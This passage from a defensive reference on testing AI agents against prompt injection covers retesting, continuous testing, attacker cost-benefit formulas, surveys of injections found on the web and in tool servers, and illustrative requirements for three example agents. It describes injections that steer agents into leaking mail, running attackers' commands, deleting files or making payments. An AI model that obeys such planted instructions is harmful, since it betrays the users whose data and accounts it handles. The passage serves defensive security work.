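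Training a model to resist one attack route sometimes makes it more vulnerable to another. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training taught early versions of the model to recognise instructions planted in tool results, but also made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes in. A retest limited to tool results would have shown only the improvement.

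Testers should add new scenarios when an agent gains a tool, because the old ones can't include attacks that the tool makes possible. CAISI gave its AgentDojo agent a command line and added the attacker goal of making it download and run an untrusted program. It also added other goals, such as making the agent send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. Its attacks often succeeded in all the new areas. If the email assistant can now open shared files, its earlier results for email remain useful, but they don't apply to instructions planted in those files.

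A change to the prompt can matter as much as a new model. For example, the warning that DeepMind added to Gemini 2.5's prompt stopped most of TAP's attacks on calendar data. A developer who later removes such a warning to shorten the prompt could lose most of that protection. Running full adaptive tests after every edit would be expensive, so a reasonable compromise is to replay all saved attacks first. If any attack that used to fail now succeeds, the developer should run the full test. If none does, a short adaptive run is still sensible, because replayed attacks can miss a weakness that the edit created.

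Developers should sometimes retest an unchanged agent, because a new attack method can make an old pass obsolete, as the difference between AutoPI and CtH on the same Qwen model suggests. They can run each important new method against the current agent at the original budget to see whether the agent still meets the requirement.

A pass also needs an expiry date, because attackers may develop methods that the developer doesn't hear about. The right interval has no obvious formula, but a developer can estimate it by attacking last year's version with this year's methods. If a version that passed at 500 attempts a year ago now fails at 50, twelve months was too long. This test requires the old version, its tools and its prompt, which is a good reason to archive all of them after each test.

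### Testing that continues after release

When an agent is tested only at intervals, attackers can keep working on it between tests. Continuous testing, which Google uses for its office products, is one way to shorten the time an agent goes untested.

The benefit depends on who finds a weakness first. As an invented example, suppose outsiders would need 12 months on average to find a particular weakness in the email assistant, and the developer's testers would need three. If both search independently at a constant rate, the testers get there first with probability

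(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/12) = 80%

If the assistant has five such weaknesses, the chance that the testers find every one first is 0.8^5, or 33%. If each repair takes a month, during which outsiders can still find the weakness, the chance falls to 22%. Doubling the testers' speed would raise that to about 37%. Continuous testing can reduce the damage, but it doesn't make an agent safe to release if a single successful attack would be dangerous.

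Continuous testing can also give a developer an excuse to release too early, on the grounds that later tests will catch whatever the first one missed. Users bear the risk in the meantime. A developer that plans to rely on continuous testing should still require the agent to pass before release, and should decide in advance which results would lead it to withdraw a tool or take the agent offline. Otherwise, a failed test after release may lead only to another round of training.

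The repairs need checking too. If testers find one injection and the developer trains the model on thousands of variations of it, the attack success rate may fall in the next report even though other techniques work as well as before. To guard against this, the developer can keep two sets of results. Results from a fixed collection of saved attacks show whether old weaknesses have returned, while results from attackers and techniques that change each round show whether the agent resists new attacks.

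## Raising the required effort with permissions and exposure

A developer with a repeatable test still has to choose the attacker budget that the agent must withstand. Economists who study computer crime suggest starting from the principle that an attack should cost the attacker more than it yields.

### Making an attack cost more than it yields

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. He suggests that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He adds in a footnote that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

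A company isn't safe just because breaking into its system costs more than its own data is worth. Schechter and Smith point out in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* that a thief considers every installation that one exploit can reach. With agents, one exploit can usually reach many installations, because thousands of people use the same assistant.

Suppose a thief sends one injection to many copies of an agent. Her expected profit is

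N(pV − c) − D

where *N* is the number of copies she can reach, *p* the share of them on which the injection succeeds, *V* her gain from each success, *c* the cost of delivering the injection to one copy, and *D* the cost of discovering it. With *N* = 10,000, *p* = 1%, *V* = $50 and *c* = $0.01, she gains $0.50 per copy on average and spends one cent, so she can spend up to $4,900 on discovery before she loses money. If each success brings her $5,000, she can spend about $500,000 on the same injection.

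A developer can also turn the formula round to find the success rate at which a thief who has spent *D* only breaks even:

p = (c + D/N)/V

The developer can allow a higher attack success rate when attackers have to spend more, and a lower one when the agent has more users or gives access to something more valuable.

The inputs are hard to estimate, even for a crime that security companies have watched for years. Overson, in slides for a software conference, says automated attempts to take over online accounts cost less than $0.002 each, succeed 0.2% to 2% of the time, and yield between a couple of dollars and more than $150 per account. At those rates, 100,000 attempts cost $200 and bring in about $400 at the low end and $300,000 at the high end. The discovery cost that would deter this criminal is therefore anything from $200 to almost $300,000.

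Schechter would estimate the cost to break by offering rewards. If someone accepts $1,000 for a working attack, the cost to break is at most about $1,000. If a developer offers $1,000 for every vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop, the cost to break is at least $1,000. Only the upper limit works well for injections. Training a model against one injection makes similar ones succeed less often but doesn't rule them out, so the reports might never stop.

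### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most internet users neglect basic precautions, yet only a small share of them come to harm each year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) attribute this to attackers' need to profit on average. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog can occasionally get into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield.

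Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, separates attacks whose cost hardly rises with the number of victims, such as spam, from those that need work on each victim. Criminals who use the second kind must find victims worth the work. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must pay off, the criminal needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. His earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that such attacks pay only where a few people have most of the value and outsiders can see who they are.

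An attacker also has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs people who will accept a reversible payment and send on an irreversible one. According to Herley, the supply of these people limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. *V* is therefore the amount the criminal can earn, which may be much less than the account balance.

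Agents probably weaken the protection people get when attackers can't easily tell who is worth robbing. Schechter and Smith count it as a drawback of automated theft that nobody is there to recognise what is valuable on each machine. A hijacked email assistant can find the valuable material itself by searching the mailbox for invoices or passwords, and send the attacker only what it finds. An attack that used to need an hour of reading per victim may then take no more effort than spam. Turning access into money is still difficult, unless the agent can make payments.

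### Which terms permissions and exposure change

Permissions mainly change *V*. A thief gains almost nothing from an assistant that can only read public pages, but she can steal up to the spending limit of one that can pay bills.

Exposure affects three terms in the formula. The number of running copies sets *N*. How easily outsiders can put text before the agent affects *c*, since an attacker can send an email for almost nothing but may have to take over an employee's account to edit an internal document. Exposure also lowers *D*, because Schechter's definition refers to the cheapest attack that anyone can find, and opening an agent to the whole internet exposes it to more people who might find a cheap one.

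The table starts from the example with 10,000 copies and changes one thing at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Most the thief can spend on discovery |
|---|---|
| None | $4,900 |
| The agent has 100,000 copies | $49,000 |
| The agent may make payments, so *V* rises to $5,000 | $499,900 |
| Training halves the success rate to 0.5% | $2,400 |
| Only known contacts can reach the agent, so *c* rises to $0.40 | $1,000 |
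| Each use has a 0.1% chance of exposing the injection, after which it stops working | About $490 |

The last row uses Schechter and Smith's model of a thief who robs one victim after another. If each use exposes her method with probability *q*, she can use it about 1/*q* times on average, provided there are many more victims than that. Here 1/*q* is 1,000, so she reaches a tenth of the copies. Doubling *q* would halve her income again, even if the provider never caught her.

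The thief can avoid some of this by sending all her messages at once, before the provider reacts. But Schechter and Smith argue that each extra victim adds to her risk of losing everything. If every message adds 0.01 percentage points to that risk, she does best by attacking about 4,900 copies and expects roughly $1,200 before discovery costs. Monitoring still helps the defender, but less than against a patient thief.

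A provider that runs the agent on its own servers can update every copy at once. With ordinary software, it can take more than six months for 90% of vulnerable systems to receive a repair, according to evidence cited in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021). But a fast update helps only if it also stops reworded versions of the injection.

### Attackers who aren't after money

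The profit formula applies only to thieves. Schechter and Smith note that a competitor can gain from a victim's losses, and that terrorists value damage even if they steal nothing. Herley also limits his argument to crime for money. Whoever published the altered version of Cline's command-line tool installed a harmless program on users' machines and made no obvious profit, so a developer relying on the formula would not have expected the attack. For spies and vandals, the developer has to start from what they can do.

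The formula also ignores any harm to the victim that exceeds the attacker's gain. Suppose an injection works on 1% of 100,000 email assistants. Each success earns the criminal $5 and costs the victim $200 in lost time and replaced accounts. The criminal makes $5,000, while the victims lose $200,000. An attack that deletes files may earn the attacker nothing and still destroy weeks of a company's work. A developer should estimate the victims' loss separately and reject an agent if that loss is intolerable, even if no attacker could profit.

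Finally, only the first attacker pays *D*. Once the injection is public, the next one makes a profit whenever

p > c/V

With a gain of $5 and a delivery cost of one cent, this means any success rate above 0.2%.

### What attackers are seen to spend

Observed attacks appear to take little effort. In 2026, Google published a survey of injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. It searched for well-known phrases, used Gemini to separate real injections from articles about injections, and had people check the results. Most of what it found was harmless, such as pranks, requests to recommend a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away.

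A small number of pages tried to steal data, and some contained commands to delete all the files on the reader's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed, and mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would roughly triple them in a year, but Google doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could come from few pages.

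An independent survey, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It searched 1.2 billion addresses in the same archive, along with two databases of internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections. In the archive, injections appeared on 285 of 24.8 million sites, or about one in 87,000, and site operators had placed 81% of them. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases, an average of about 270 copies each, and the most common is only an instruction to return random numbers. Most of the people who placed these injections therefore needed no more effort to find them than copying a line of text.

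Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing the injections, which rarely worked. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received plain text, but compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was left in.

Setting the required effort just above this level would be a mistake. Both surveys looked for known phrases, so they mostly missed attackers who write something new, and those attackers put in the most effort. The surveys also covered public pages and server responses rather than private email or shared documents.

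Injections may look more common in other channels, such as the tools an agent uses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers (programs that supply agents with tools) that it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained injections or poisoned tool descriptions. That figure covers only the flagged servers, and it comes from a company that sells protection. Publishing a tool also takes an attacker more work than copying a line onto a web page.

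Attackers also have little reason to put in more effort than they need to. Allodi and colleagues call them "work-averse". Developing a new exploit takes a lot of work up front, so an attacker who targets the general public keeps using the old one until it is no longer profitable. The researchers tested this model on two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec, and the data supported it. They also cite earlier findings that attackers used only about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities. Anyone who judged attackers' ability by those 100 would have badly underestimated it. Injections on the web may be crude for the same reason. If so, attackers will improve them once the crude ones fail or agents become more valuable targets.

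There are signs of this already. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. Google expects more and better attacks because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work with agents of their own. Observed effort is therefore better used as a minimum. No developer should release an agent that obeys injections already in circulation, but resisting them is weak evidence that an agent would withstand an attacker who spends a week on it.

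### How other industries grade the requirement

Several industries already set stricter requirements for products that can do more damage. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines three assurance levels. "Basic" covers known basic risks, "substantial" covers attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. The level must match the risk of the product's intended use, in terms of the probability and impact of an incident. In the European version of the Common Criteria, "substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or 2 and "high" to AVA_VAN.3 and above.

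IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, has four security levels. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks that use simple means and few resources. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of the particular kind of system. Level 4 protects against attackers with the same means and knowledge but extensive resources and high motivation.

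Under IEC 62443, a plant operator divides the site into zones, sets a target security level for each rather than one for the whole site, and identifies every connection between them. This is the most useful idea for agents, because it lets a developer set a low target for the model and a high one for whatever guards the credentials. It would also have suited Cline, whose shared cache was a connection between zones.

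The car industry's standard, ISO/SAE 21434, combines harm and effort most directly. Engineers rate the impact of an attack as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They can rate its feasibility with the same five factors as the Common Criteria, where a higher score means a less feasible attack. A matrix then turns the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. If a manufacturer uses the example matrix in the standard's annex and accepts no risk above 2, the lowest score it can tolerate for a working attack rises with the impact:

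| Impact of the attack | Lowest tolerable score |
|---|---|
| Negligible | 0 |
| Moderate | 14 |
| Major | 20 |
| Severe | 25 |

The invented injection against the email assistant scored 10. The manufacturer could accept it if the result were negligible, and in no other case.

These schemes handle permissions better than exposure. The matrix for cars has no column for the number of vehicles one attack can reach, and the EU and industrial levels describe the attacker but not the number of product copies an attack can reach. A developer who uses one of these schemes should therefore raise the impact rating of any attack that works on many copies at once.

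The field has not yet agreed on a similar scale for agents. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the structure with a matrix of five ways a risk can enter an agent's work and seven kinds of harm. A planted email can make an agent leak data or move money, and an agent might delete a file because of an email or a compromised tool. Separating entry routes from harms makes it easier to see which combinations a test has missed. *AgentCanary* uses the matrix to design test tasks and doesn't claim that its 35 combinations are equally likely, so a good score across them doesn't measure how much attacker effort an agent can withstand.

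Buyers should be even more careful with grades that companies give to their own agents or to agents they are paid to protect. A label such as "enterprise-grade" can replace an effort requirement only if it specifies an attacker, a budget and an allowed success rate, and if someone with no stake in the result can repeat the test.

### Requirements for the three agents

The values in the following table are illustrative. No agency or standard has set them, and the amounts of money behind them are invented. The coding agent has two rows, one for each zone it should have.

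| What testers attack | Attacker | Budget | Highest success rate allowed | Limits required whatever the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page summariser | Hobbyist with free tools | 8 hours; 500 attempts per scenario | False or slanted summary in 10% of scenarios | No private data; no tools that send or change anything |
| Email assistant | Professional criminal working alone, with her own subscription | 40 hours; 1,000 attempts per scenario | Private data reaches the attacker in 1% of scenarios | Mail to new addresses only if the user types the address; no loading of outside images |
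| Coding agent: the model | The same criminal, filing public bug reports | 40 hours; 1,000 attempts per scenario | Attacker's command runs in 5% of scenarios | Disposable machine; no credentials; no storage shared with the release job |
| Coding agent: the program that publishes releases | Organised group of experts | 5,000 hours, with the source code | No working attack | Publishes only builds that a maintainer has signed |

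The attackers correspond roughly to the three weakest of RAND's five classes. The first two rows use the share of scenarios broken as the value of *p*. This is cautious because a message sent to thousands of people can succeed only in situations where at least one message would work.

#### The page summariser

The most likely attacker is a hobbyist, because an attack would earn so little. Suppose a shop owner wants summaries of her page to praise her products, 50,000 people will have it summarised, and each slanted summary earns her $0.05. Eight hours of her time at $30 an hour cost $240. Delivery costs nothing, so she breaks even at a success rate of 9.6%, rounded to 10% in the table. Even a hobbyist can make the 500 attempts, because a free search program can run them in minutes on a small model.

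The limits keep the gain this low. If the developer later lets the summariser read the user's other browser tabs, the row no longer applies.

The shop owner is arguably too harmless an example. Someone who slants summaries about medicines or an election can do serious harm without earning anything, and one slanted summary in ten would be far too many. A developer who expects such use should lower the allowed rate to 1% and hire specialists in those subjects to write the scenarios. Others might drop the test completely because the web is full of slanted pages and readers already know it.

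#### The email assistant

The professional criminal is a reasonable choice because anyone can subscribe to the assistant, practise in private and send mail to strangers. Suppose she can reach 100,000 users, earns $5 from each mailbox and pays one cent to deliver each message. Forty hours of expert work at $200 an hour cost $8,000, so she breaks even at

(0.01 + 8,000/100,000)/5 = 1.8%

The invented rule near the start of this reference allowed 2%, which would leave her a profit of $1,000. At 1%, she would lose $4,000. The 1% limit also leaves a little room for error in the estimates, but if she could earn $50 per mailbox, the break-even rate would fall to 0.18%.

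The number of attempts depends on how fast automated attacks run. To support a 1% limit at 95% confidence, testers need about 300 scenarios with none broken. At a thousand attempts per scenario, the test requires 300,000 attempts. Damianakis and Psounis made about 100 attempts a minute against Claude Haiku 5.5, and at that speed the test would take 50 hours.

A model would probably not pass this test by itself. Attacks succeeded in six of 97 scenarios against Haiku, and no model in the comparison that Schneier quotes kept the attack success rate below 1% over even 15 attempts. The limits are meant to make up the difference, since the test counts an attack as successful only when private data gets out. Under the table's rules, the user must type a new address instead of approving one the assistant suggests, because most of the developers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous request when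 it appeared on their screens. The ban on outside images blocks a route that attackers have used against another company's assistant.

Anyone who advises journalists or government ministers would reject this row, because a spy who wants one particular mailbox doesn't care about profit and may spend months on it. Journalists and ministers need an assistant that can withstand the organised group in the last row, or one that can't send private data at all. Other critics would find the limits too strict, because people want the assistant partly to reply to strangers. They could allow replies to the address a message came from, as long as the assistant hadn't opened any other mail while writing the reply.

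The publication of attacks is a more serious problem. At a success rate of 1%, someone who copies a known injection makes $4,000 from the same 100,000 users, because she pays nothing for discovery. Choosing a better budget doesn't solve this, so the developer has to replay newly published attacks quickly and be ready to switch off sending if one succeeds in more than 0.2% of cases, the rate at which copying becomes profitable.

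#### The coding agent

Suppose the agent held the publishing credential, 50,000 customers installed each release, and an attacker could earn $20 from each customer. A reliable injection would then be worth $1,000,000, or 5,000 hours of expert work, which would take one person almost three years. No published test of a language model comes near that much effort, so under the table's rules the model can't keep the credential.

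The 5,000 hours apply to the program that publishes releases. Six experts from several fields could put in that many hours in about six months. Such an attack scores 25 points in the Common Criteria table, which is the pass mark for AVA_VAN.5. Evaluators wouldn't have to spend 5,000 hours themselves, because they can read the source code of a small program and check what it accepts. The allowed rate is zero because an attacker who finds a fault in such a program can usually exploit it every time.

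Once the credential is gone, the formula would put almost no limit on how often the model can be hijacked, because an attacker who hijacks an agent on a disposable machine gains only some free computing time and the chance to mislabel bug reports. The 5% limit is a safeguard in case the developer has overlooked a connection, as Cline did. If there is a 10% chance of such a gap, the combined risk is about 0.5% per scenario, provided the hijacking and the gap are independent. They may not be, because a capable agent can help the attacker look for the gap.

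A company could reasonably drop the model's requirement and spend the money on checking the isolation instead. A strict system designer would do this, and it is probably right for a company that can afford only one test. A small company might also object to the last row, since a high-level evaluation can cost more than the product earns. It can instead have a maintainer publish each release by hand, using a signing device that somebody else has already had certified. An attacker would then have to deceive the maintainer, who should therefore read the changes before signing the release.
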